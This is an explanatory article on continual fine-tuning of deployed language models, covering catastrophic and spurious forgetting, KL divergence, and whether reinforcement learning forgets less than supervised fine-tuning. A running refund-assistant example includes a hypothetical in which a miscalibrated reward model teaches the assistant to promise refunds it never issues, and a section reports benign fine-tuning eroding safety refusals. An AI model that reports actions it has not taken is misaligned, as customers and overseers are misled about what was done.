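# Continual fine-tuning of deployed language models and the instability of reinforcement learning on out-of-distribution data

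## What are the options when a deployed model meets a new use?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After training, a developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and deploys it. People then bring it requests that its training data did not cover, because products, software and rules change. Continual fine-tuning means training the model again, often many times, to keep it up to date. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring method rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. This process can become unstable when the training text differs too much from what the model would write itself, or from what the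 scoring method can rate accurately.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model. It answers questions about deliveries, explains the returns policy, and hands the conversation to a human colleague when a customer is due a refund. The retailer now wants the assistant to issue refunds itself, using a tool called `issue_refund` that takes an order number, an amount and a reason.

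*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training after pretraining, describes how such tools work. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments, a surrounding program runs the tool and inserts the result into the conversation, and the model continues writing. So the assistant has to learn when to call the tool, how to format the request and how to use the result. For refunds, it also has to judge whether the shop owes the customer anything, and mistakes in that judgment cost money.

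### How the assistant came to be

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learned to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produced a base model, which does little except continue text. Given "Where is my parcel?", a base model might well continue with three more customer-forum questions instead of an answer.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer then trained the base model to reproduce good responses to example prompts. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the response tokens count towards the error, so the model learns to answer customers rather than imitate them.

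After that came preference training. People, or other models, compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one, and these preference data trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a score. In the standard version that Lambert sets out, the scores r of two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x predict which one a judge would prefer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

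A gap of 2 between the scores means a predicted preference of about 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 7 on its own means nothing. Reinforcement learning then used the reward model's score as its reward, the number that training tries to raise. (Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs.)

When a program can check the result, the reward can come from that check and is called a verifiable reward. For example, a program can run unit tests on code or compare a math answer with the known one. For the refund tool, a script could confirm from a test ledger that the model refunded the right amount for the right order.

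Post-training, or the alignment phase, is everything after pretraining, and its size has changed a lot. Lambert estimates that OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and 100,000 prompts each for the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Several recipes of 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Post-training can still take much less compute than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert expects post-training's share to keep growing, so that ratio is a poor guide to today's largest models.

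### Why the weights stay fixed in service

An assistant's weights don't change when a customer thanks it for a good answer. When a chatbot appears to remember someone, it is usually looking up notes in a separate database. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, gives two reasons why developers don't let every piece of feedback alter the model. Hostile users could steer it into abusive output, and even well-meaning users would gradually wear away its original training. A third reason is that a developer can only vouch for the checkpoint it tested.

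One partial exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor. It trains its Composer model on signals from live users, tests each new checkpoint, and deploys it if the results show no regressions. A full cycle takes about five hours, and the weights still stay fixed between deployments.

### Three ways to add refunds

The developer can train the deployed checkpoint further. The data might be a few thousand refund conversations with the correct tool calls written out, or a simulated shop where the assistant attempts refunds and a script checks the ledger. This is the most direct option, because the starting weights already hold everything the assistant does and only the new behaviour needs data. A variant that takes less compute is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier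 abilities. An aligned checkpoint may also resist change. Lambert, writing about models that refuse harmless requests, says that models with extensive preference training can be much harder to alter than a base model, and that the base model is often the better place to start. He states this as accepted practice and gives no measurements for it.

The developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, typically the base model, add refund data to the old instruction and preference data, and run the alignment phase again on the mixture. The new assistant then learns refunds and deliveries together. OpenAI has described its main ChatGPT updates in much the same way. Each involves new post-training, which takes a pretrained base model through SFT and then reinforcement learning, with an evaluation before launch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way. The pretrained weights can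 stay as they are for a new use like refunds, so Transformer overstates the work when it writes that updating a model means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material. The developer still needs a full alignment run and a full round of tests. The tests matter because a second run may not reproduce the old assistant, even where the data did not change. Lambert notes that teams train with several random seeds to get the best final model, which would be pointless if every run came out the same.

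The last option is to leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. The retailer can write the tool's format and the refund rules into the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the head of each conversation. It can have a program retrieve the relevant policy document, or store notes about a customer between conversations. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models keep learning, groups such things under the name "harness", which covers memory, skills (tools and routines that the model can call) and protocols (prompts and rules).

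How well this works depends on earlier training. If the assistant's model has already practised with a wide variety of tools, a description of `issue_refund` in the prompt may be enough. If it was trained only on replies in words, it may produce a malformed call or write about refunds instead of calling the tool. Hou and colleagues also see a general trade-off as information moves from the weights to external memory and then to the prompt. It becomes easier to write and inspect, but recall becomes less dependable and capacity shrinks. A prompt has a maximum length, and a model's attention to its contents weakens well before that limit.

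A developer can use more than one of these options over time. Developers have often introduced new features, such as tool use and image understanding, during post-training, where experiments are faster and cheaper. Lambert observes that the successful features then move into earlier training stages. The retailer might start with a system prompt, collect refund conversations for a few months and add them to the next alignment run.

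### Whose responses the model learns from

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. For a language model, the policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each possible response y to a prompt x. The support assistant is a policy, and every update to its weights changes that policy slightly.

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model now in training. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as human agents, another company's model or last month's version of the assistant. Strictly, a single update turns on-policy data into off-policy data. After each update to the model behind Cursor's code suggestions, the suggestions already collected came from the previous policy, so Cursor had to deploy the new checkpoint to users to collect new ones, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training often use "on-policy"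 more loosely, for any response from the checkpoint that began the current stage, even if the model has been updated many times since.

To say how far one policy has moved from another, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Suppose a customer wants her money back for a broken kettle, and only two responses exist: a reply in words and a tool call. The old assistant, Q, replies in words with probability 0.99 and calls the tool with probability 0.01. The retrained assistant, P, does each half the time. With natural logarithms,

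KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

KL divergence usually has different values in the two directions, so it is not a true distance, although engineers often call it one. Rare responses also affect the two values differently. If the old assistant had called the tool only once in a thousand times, KL(P ‖ Q) would rise to 2.76, and it would keep rising without limit as that probability approached zero. KL(Q ‖ P) would rise only to 0.685 and could never exceed 0.693.

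Reinforcement learning for language models usually puts the current policy in the place of P and a fixed reference model, often the SFT checkpoint, in the place of Q. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near the reference. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the training program samples some from the current policy and averages the difference in log-probability between the two models. The penalty exists to stop the policy from chasing reward into nonsense. But if the reference almost never calls the refund tool, the same penalty also charges for exactly the behaviour the retailer wants.

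### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution data"

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives or learns from. People call new data out-of-distribution when they lie far outside the training data. The term covers at least three problems with different remedies.

The prompts may be unfamiliar to the model. For example, a customer writes that her order arrived in two parcels, that she sent one back and that a voucher covered part of the price. The prompt also includes a refund tool's format and a machine-readable order record above her message. The assistant's alignment data contained nothing similar, so there is little reason to trust its habits here, regardless of what it writes.

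The prompt can also be ordinary ("please refund order 4471") while the response in the training data is unfamiliar. Suppose the retailer trains on logs from its human agents, who typed terse commands that the assistant would produce perhaps once in ten thousand attempts. These data are off-policy, as are replies from last week's assistant, but last week's replies are often harmless in this respect because this week's version may give them almost the same probability. Problems arise when the probabilities are far apart, because many reinforcement learning methods correct for the mismatch with an importance ratio (the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it), and that ratio can take extreme values.

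The reward model can score responses unreliably even when the prompt is familiar and the assistant wrote the response itself. The retailer's reward model learned from comparisons between courteous paragraphs. Suppose it now has to score one response that warmly assures the customer her refund is on its way but never calls the tool, and another that makes the correct call and adds "Done, refund issued." Because its training comparisons included no tool calls, it may well score the first higher, and reinforcement learning would then teach the assistant to promise refunds that never arrive. Sampling fresh responses from the current policy doesn't fix this, but checking the ledger does, at least for the payment. Hou and colleagues caution that many real tasks have no such check, and deciding whether to bend the rules for a loyal customer is surely one of them.

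### Stability and plasticity

All three ways of adding refunds face a tension between plasticity, the model's capacity to learn new tasks, and stability, its ability to keep what it learned from old ones. Hou and colleagues state the classical version of the problem as a sequence of tasks 1 to K, where each task k has its own data distribution D_k and loss L_k, a measure of error. At step k, the model should fit the new task while keeping the total expected loss over all tasks so far, Σ_{i≤k} E_{D_i}[L_i], low. This is difficult because the data from earlier tasks are gone or only partly available.

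For the assistant, plasticity means learning to issue refunds, and stability means still answering delivery questions correctly and still declining to give out another customer's address. Training the current checkpoint on refund data alone is the classical continual-learning problem, which is hard because the old data is missing from training. A developer that kept its old data can avoid this by running the alignment phase again on old and new data together. That only helps preserve behaviour recorded in the old data, and later rounds of training may have added behaviour that nobody wrote down.

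Leaving the weights alone keeps them stable, but the tension then arises in the memory around them. Hou and colleagues describe how stale and low-quality entries accumulate there until retrieval suffers. If the retailer shortens its refund window from thirty days to fourteen and both documents stay in the database, the assistant may quote either.

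## Why does training on a new use damage what the model already does?

The retailer's assistant will have to produce refund calls with the same weights it uses to answer delivery questions. If the developer trains on refund conversations alone, every update lowers the error on refunds, with no check on how it affects delivery answers. A model with two weights is enough to show how this can damage them.

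### Two tasks, two weights

Suppose the old task works whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the model sits at (1, 1). The new task needs w₁ = 3. The two errors are

L_old = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and L_new = (w₁ − 3)².

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The size of the step depends on the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when that weight changes. L_new does not depend on w₂, so training on the new task alone leaves w₂ at 1 and moves w₁ from 1 to 3. At (3, 1) the new error is zero, but w₁ + w₂ is now 4, so the old error has risen from 0 to 4.

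The weights (3, −1) would have satisfied both tasks, but the new data gave no reason to lower w₂. Training on L_old + L_new provides one. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. The first joint step goes from (1, 1) to (1.4, 1), the same as training on the new task alone, because the old error starts at its minimum and has no gradient there. From the second step on, the old error pushes both weights down. Joint training still damages the old task at first, as the sum climbs to about 2.61 after three steps, but it repairs the damage as the weights approach (3, −1) and the sum returns to 2.

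The same reasoning applies to a model of any size. After a small step on the new task, the old error changes by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new),

where η is the step size and g_old and g_new list the gradients of the two errors for every weight. If the product g_old · g_new is positive, the old task improves without any training of its own. If it is negative, the old task gets worse, and researchers call this interference.

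Some conflicts have no solution. If the new task needed w₁ + w₂ = 5, joint training would settle on a sum of 3.5, which is wrong for both tasks. The retailer's switch from a thirty-day to a fourteen-day refund window is one such conflict. The same question now has a different correct answer, so the developer should delete the old refund-window examples.

### What sequential fine-tuning cost in 2023

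Early measurements used small models. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a given passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines under constraints such as containing a given word. Along the way, they tested abilities that none of these tasks trained.

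BLOOMZ-7.1B, one of the largest models tested, fell from 48.8% to 33.1% in reading comprehension and from 59.2% to 49.2% in reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it fell from 33.1% to 25.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Larger versions of BLOOMZ lost more of their MMLU performance because they started with higher scores, an explanation Luo and colleagues also offer. Averaged over the training sequence, the relative loss was 9.5% for the 1.1B version and 18.4% for the 7.1B version. All four sizes ended between 23.8% and 25.6%, which is about chance.

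They also checked whether earlier instruction training protects a model. Over the five tasks, LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. But BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM with instruction training, lost more than BLOOM did, so the evidence for a protective effect comes from a single pair of models.

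The benchmark *TRACE* is closer to the retailer's situation because it tests chat models, which have already been through an alignment phase, as a deployed assistant has. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained five chat models of 7 and 13 billion weights on eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples each. The tasks included science questions, summaries of council meetings, Chinese and German text, Python code and arithmetic.

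The worst loss was in mathematics, where Llama-2-13B-Chat fell from 43.1% to 2.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. (The paper's abstract gives the starting score as 28.8%, but its averages use 43.1%.) On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model fell from 49.7% to 19.5%. It also followed general instructions less well. But its score on a question-answering test in 11 languages rose from 27.7 to 32.3, possibly because two of the eight training tasks were in Chinese and German.

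A developer who tracks only an average score can miss a large loss in one skill. The smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat's mean score across six general benchmarks fell by only 2.6 points, which might be mistaken for noise. Its mathematics score fell by 22.6 points, but gains of 9.8 points in the multilingual test and 7.3 in reading comprehension partly offset that loss in the average.

### Newer models, and training that touches few weights

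Newer models also forget, even without training on a sequence of tasks. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on versions of Luo's five writing tasks, with 1,000 examples per task and apparently one task per run.

They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the frozen weight matrices and trains only the thin ones. The trained weights came to less than 0.5% of the model's size, and many practitioners assume that such a small change cannot do much harm. The table shows the mean over six general benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction-following.

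| Model size | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 |
| 3B | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| 7B | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 |
| 14B | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 |

After training, the 14B model scored below the untouched 1.5B model. Its answers on the new tasks became slightly more similar to the reference answers, with the similarity score rising 2.9 points from about 81. Training only a small number of weights did little to protect the model because the product of the two thin matrices is as large as the original matrix, so it can change every entry.

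Wang and colleagues had already found mixed results for LoRA. After training on eight new tasks, Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 24.7% on GSM8K with LoRA and 2.1% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA led to a much lower average on the new tasks (28.0 against 49.9) and damaged instruction-following more.

The largest model again lost more than the smallest in Riemer's results, with a relative loss of 31% compared with 19%. A floor at chance explains this difference less easily than the earlier one. But Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets the step size, in trial runs on the 3B model and then used it for all four sizes, so it may have been too high for the largest.

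Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report smaller losses in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three models on 19,000 correct math solutions written by a much larger model. The mean score on three general benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 76.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 76.6 to 70.6 for GLM4-9B and from 84.8 to 81.6 for Qwen2.5-32B. The largest model lost the least, but the three come from different families, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

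The models' gains in math varied far more than their losses elsewhere. The 32B model's math average rose from 43.8 to 66.5, while its performance elsewhere fell by 3.2 points. Qwen3-4B was already good at math and gained only 1.1 points, but lost 4.6 elsewhere. A developer should therefore measure how well the deployed model handles the new use before training it, because a model that already does it fairly well may gain little and still lose just as much elsewhere. None of these experiments used a model above 32 billion weights, so they don't show how much a current flagship model would lose.

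### The tokens that cause the damage

Diao and colleagues also looked for the part of the training text that does the harm. For every token they recorded two numbers. One was the probability p that the model gave to that token before training on it. The other was the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy is close to zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token, and high when it spreads the probability over many. If both numbers are low, the model was nearly certain of some other token. Diao and colleagues call this a confident conflict.

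They then repeated the fine-tuning but ignored the error on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% on both measures. The loss of general ability almost disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they removed the suspected cause, but it comes from a pilot experiment on a few benchmarks.

Some arithmetic shows why such tokens matter. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. When training raises the probability of a target token, the gradient for each raw score equals that token's probability, minus 1 for the target. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01:

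- If the model spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens, training pulls the target's score up with a strength of 0.99 and pushes each of the others down by only 0.01. The target was level with its rivals from the start.
- If the model put 0.98 on a single rival, training pulls the target up by 0.99 and pushes the rival down by 0.98. The target's score has to gain ln(0.98 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6 on the rival's before the two are even equally likely.

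In the second case, the weights have to move further and undo a strong preference that the model may need for other prompts. Text that a model samples from itself contains few tokens that contradict its strong preferences, which is one reason to expect reinforcement learning to cause less forgetting.

The retailer's assistant has only ever replied in words, so it will give almost all the probability to starting its reply to a complaint with a word such as "I'm" or "Sorry". The opening token of every refund call is therefore a confident conflict. If the developer ignores such tokens during training, the assistant keeps its old behaviour but may never learn to open a tool call. Diao and colleagues' full method gradually reduces the weight of low-entropy tokens instead of cutting them out, and they report that it also did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on tool-use tasks. Their models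 had presumably seen tool calls before, so they would have given the opening token a higher probability than the retailer's assistant does.

### When the knowledge is still there

A fall in a test score can also exaggerate what a model has lost. *SAE-FD* (2026), a paper on a method for reducing forgetting, describes the scoring of *TRACE*, a benchmark still in use. In four of TRACE's eight tasks, an output counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. A model that puts the right label in a sentence therefore gets zero, the same score as a model that gives the wrong label.

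Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, reran the TRACE sequence with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero, then rebounded while the model trained on a different task. Training on a different task should not restore knowledge the model has lost. They concluded that part of the measured drop in accuracy is spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps its knowledge but loses its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply that knowledge in the form the task requires.

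To test this, they needed to know exactly which facts a model had learned and when, so they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. The main experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a new model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. This was the old task, and it taught the model how to answer but no new facts.
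3. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never met, which was the new task.
4. At many checkpoints along the way, they took a copy of the model, trained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half.

Within 150 steps of training on the new task, accuracy on the old one fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But the briefly retrained copies answered nearly 100% of the held-out questions correctly at that same point, and still answered 96% correctly at the end of the new task. The retraining data did not contain the facts needed for the held-out questions, so those facts must have remained in the weights.

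Zheng and colleagues describe a model's performance as the sum of its task alignment and its knowledge. A product would fit their results better, because a model with almost all of its knowledge but little alignment scored only about 10%.

They also found that in the first 150 steps, the gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions, and the updates fell almost entirely within the space of changes that had taught the old task. In effect, those steps undid the earlier fine-tuning. Even with a fifth of the old data mixed in, performance on the old task fell at first and recovered later, much as the sum in the two-weight example overshot and came back.

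*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) offers an explanation for how training can do so much damage so quickly. On this account, alignment is often shallow, meaning it mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Every later token depends on those first ones, so a wrong opening can spoil an answer the model could otherwise have given. For example, if the assistant opens a reply about a delivery with the start of a tool call, it can't use what it knows about parcels in that reply.

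As a simple remedy, Zheng and colleagues proposed freezing the bottom layers, the ones nearest the input, while the rest of the network learns the new task. When they froze seven layers and stopped training once the model had mastered the new task, its accuracy on the old task ended at 44% instead of 11%. The best of the other methods that stored no old data reached about 23% with the new task learned equally well. Replay, which mixes some old data into the new training, reached 77%. With freezing, the model still lost more than half of its old performance, even though it retained nearly all the knowledge.

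Freezing layers also makes the model less able to learn. On TRACE, whose tasks resemble what chat models already do, freezing three layers raised the final average from 47.4 to 53.2. But in a test where the model had to learn a series of corrected facts, freezing three layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%. Freezing only one layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised it to 70.9%. Refunds involve a new output format and new judgments, so the retailer would probably have to freeze lightly or not at all.

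In the main experiment, all the old facts came from pretraining, and fine-tuning taught only the manner of answering. Its results are therefore weak evidence about knowledge or judgment that a model acquired during alignment, such as how the retailer treats late parcels. But the retailer could easily repeat the recovery test by briefly retraining the damaged assistant on half of its old delivery conversations and testing it on the other half. If performance returns, a short repair may be enough; otherwise, the assistant will have to relearn what it lost.

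### Refusals can erode too

A model also learns to refuse harmful requests during the alignment phase, and later training can weaken this habit. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary public datasets with no harmful intent. They then sent both models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

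One pass through Alpaca's instruction data raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, another general instruction set, had a somewhat weaker effect, raising the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Llama-2's fine-tuning used the official recipe, so careless settings don't explain the result, although a higher learning rate or smaller batches generally made it worse. These are old models, so the figures can't be applied precisely to current ones, but they show that a developer can weaken refusals unintentionally, even with no suspicious data.

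The erosion was uneven. Across the datasets, both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered some categories better than others. A safety test that covers only one kind of request could easily miss these differences.

That may partly explain why *TRACE*, by Wang and colleagues, found safety largely unaffected, although Hou and colleagues cite it as evidence that sequential training erodes safety. GPT-4 compared each model's answers from before and after training on the eight tasks and rated most pairs as ties. The test used 178 prompts, all about hateful speech. The training data also differed, since TRACE's tasks are narrow, such as labelling text or completing a line of code, while Alpaca and Dolly consist of thousands of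 varied requests that the model should simply fulfil. It seems plausible that data like Alpaca and Dolly would do more to weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

Refund data would lie somewhere in between. The conversations are narrow in subject, but if the assistant grants the customer's request in every one, they also train it to comply. The retailer should at least check whether its assistant still refuses to give out another customer's address.

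At least some of this loss can be reversed. Zheng and colleagues found that after a short fine-tuning run had removed a model's refusals, an equally short run on examples of refusing restored nearly all of them. They measured the share of harmful requests that the model refused, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The result therefore shows that the model could still refuse, but not that it could still tell when to.

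### Forgetting and learning the wrong lesson

Suppose the retailer builds its training set from completed refunds, because those are easy to find in the logs. In every conversation, the customer asks for a refund and the assistant grants it. The assistant may well learn to grant a refund to anyone who asks. If so, it has learned a wrong general rule from the new data rather than forgotten how to judge refunds, which it never knew how to do.

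The two problems need different remedies. If the assistant has forgotten how to handle deliveries, testing it on old delivery conversations will reveal the error, and training on them will correct it. But if it has learned to refund everyone who asks, it can still answer every old delivery conversation correctly, and replaying old examples won't correct it because none of them contradicts the rule. The retailer needs new examples in which a customer asks for a refund and shouldn't get one.

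The mathematics results in *TRACE* may be a case of this. Wang and colleagues tried replaying 10% of the earlier data during training, together with a small set of general instructions and answers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the final average on the eight tasks from 48.7 to 55.5 and removed the forgetting among them. Yet the model scored 3.0% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, no better than the 3.5% without replay. The 13B model recovered 17 points on the reasoning benchmark BBH, but its mathematics score stayed at 3.0%.

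The form of the training answers is a likely cause. TRACE includes two sets of arithmetic problems whose answers are bare numbers with no working. A model trained on them could learn to state a number at once, which is a poor way to solve a word problem with several steps, and replaying those sets would reinforce the habit. Consistent with this, reasoning scores rose after training on the science questions, whose answers include an explanation, and fell after the other tasks. The 7B model also scored higher on GSM8K when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the reasoning for the training answers, by 12.7 points over ordinary sequential training and 13.2 points over replay.

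This evidence is not conclusive. The version with written reasoning used only 500 examples per task, and less training might do less damage whatever form the answers take. The replayed data may also have contained too little mathematics to preserve the skill, in which case the model had forgotten it after all.

It is also unclear whether forgetting alone explains the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues tested whether adding examples of safe refusals to the Alpaca data would protect GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Alpaca alone raised the model's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 refusals added, the rate after training was 21.8%; with 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the original. If the model had only forgotten how to refuse, one might expect more examples to help more. The plateau would make sense if Alpaca had also taught the model a broader rule,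 to do whatever the user asks, that a limited set of refusals did not fully counter. Qi and colleagues instead suggest that imitating sample refusals may be a weaker form of training than the reinforcement learning from human feedback that originally taught the model to refuse. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it varied the number of refusals but not the training method.

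## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which rarely conflict with its confident predictions, so it should forget less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and in most published comparisons it does. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that much of the reported gap came from aggressive SFT settings, so the size of the advantage is now disputed.

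### The same new skill, with less forgotten

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) in others. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers from larger models. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, here 64, and scores each one against the rest of the group. Correct responses earned 1 and incorrect ones 0, and the GRPO runs used no KL penalty.

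A model that learns little also forgets little, so a fair comparison has to match models on new-task accuracy. They therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update), and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Six benchmarks measured older abilities such as general knowledge, coding and instruction-following.

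As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older tasks stayed almost flat with GRPO but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the older ones.

### Forgetting follows distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best candidate was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

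E_x [ KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

A developer can compute this from the new data alone, without testing any old ability.

The experiment testing this idea used a toy task, because hundreds of full training runs on a language model would have cost too much. A small network received an image of a handwritten digit and output a digit, which counted as correct if both digits were even or both were odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. This mimics language tasks, where many different responses can be equally good. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing. Further training used only the digits, and any loss of accuracy on clothing counted as forgetting.

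One version of SFT labeled every even image 0 and every odd image 1. Another chose labels at random, using 0 or 4 for even images and 1 or 5 for odd ones. GRPO rewarded any answer of the right parity. Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and the same curve fitted both versions of SFT as well as GRPO. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the KL fit had a lower R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

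A correlation like this could arise because harsher training raises both KL divergence and forgetting. Their next test is better evidence because they changed the KL divergence deliberately. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities, dropped the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. The resulting "oracle" distribution gives only correct answers and is as close to the starting network's as any such distribution can be. SFT on labels drawn from it forgot less than GRPO did. So SFT was not harmful in itself in the toy task, but its usual labels moved the network further than necessary.

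### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose a customer is owed a refund, and the retailer's assistant responds in one of these ways:

- With probability 6%, it writes a polite sentence and makes the correct tool call.
- With probability 3%, it makes the correct call straight away.
- With probability 0.01%, it makes the correct call in the terse style of the human agents' logs.
- Otherwise it fails.

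In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the assistant samples many responses, keeps the correct ones and learns to reproduce them exactly. Correct responses make up 9.01% of its samples, so dividing their old probabilities by 0.0901 gives new probabilities of about 66.6% for polite, 33.3% for direct and 0.1% for terse. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is ln(1 / 0.0901) ≈ 2.4. Training on the human agents' logs until every response is terse would also produce a correct refund every time, but the divergence would be ln(1 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.2.

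Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's samples in this way gives the closest policy that is always correct, and that repeating the process converges to the closest such policy the model can represent. The second proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible policies that neural networks generally don't meet, so for real models it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. The second proof also concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), but this matters little in the toy task, where that direction predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

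Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions separated this effect from the effect of training on the model's own answers. GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from the model's own correct answers stayed close to the starting model and forgot little. SFT and a method that contrasted correct and wrong answers from an outside source moved further and forgot more. In this comparison, forgetting depended on where the answers came from, not on whether the method used wrong ones.

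Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. In the refund example, if the retailer's assistant never calls the tool in thousands of attempts, it earns no reward and learns nothing. It would first need some SFT, or a prompt that gets it to call the tool.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, SFT gained 11.1 points but lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. On an instruction-following test, SFT gained 25.2 points to GRPO's 18.4, but it lost 27.8 on other tasks, whereas GRPO lost 3.4. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their settings.

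Their explanation starts from the target policy of training, π*. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), which is large when the model gives little probability to responses that are likely under π*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which is large when the model often produces responses that are rare under π*. Both divergences measure the model's distance from the target policy, whereas *RL's Razor* used KL divergence to measure its distance from the starting model.

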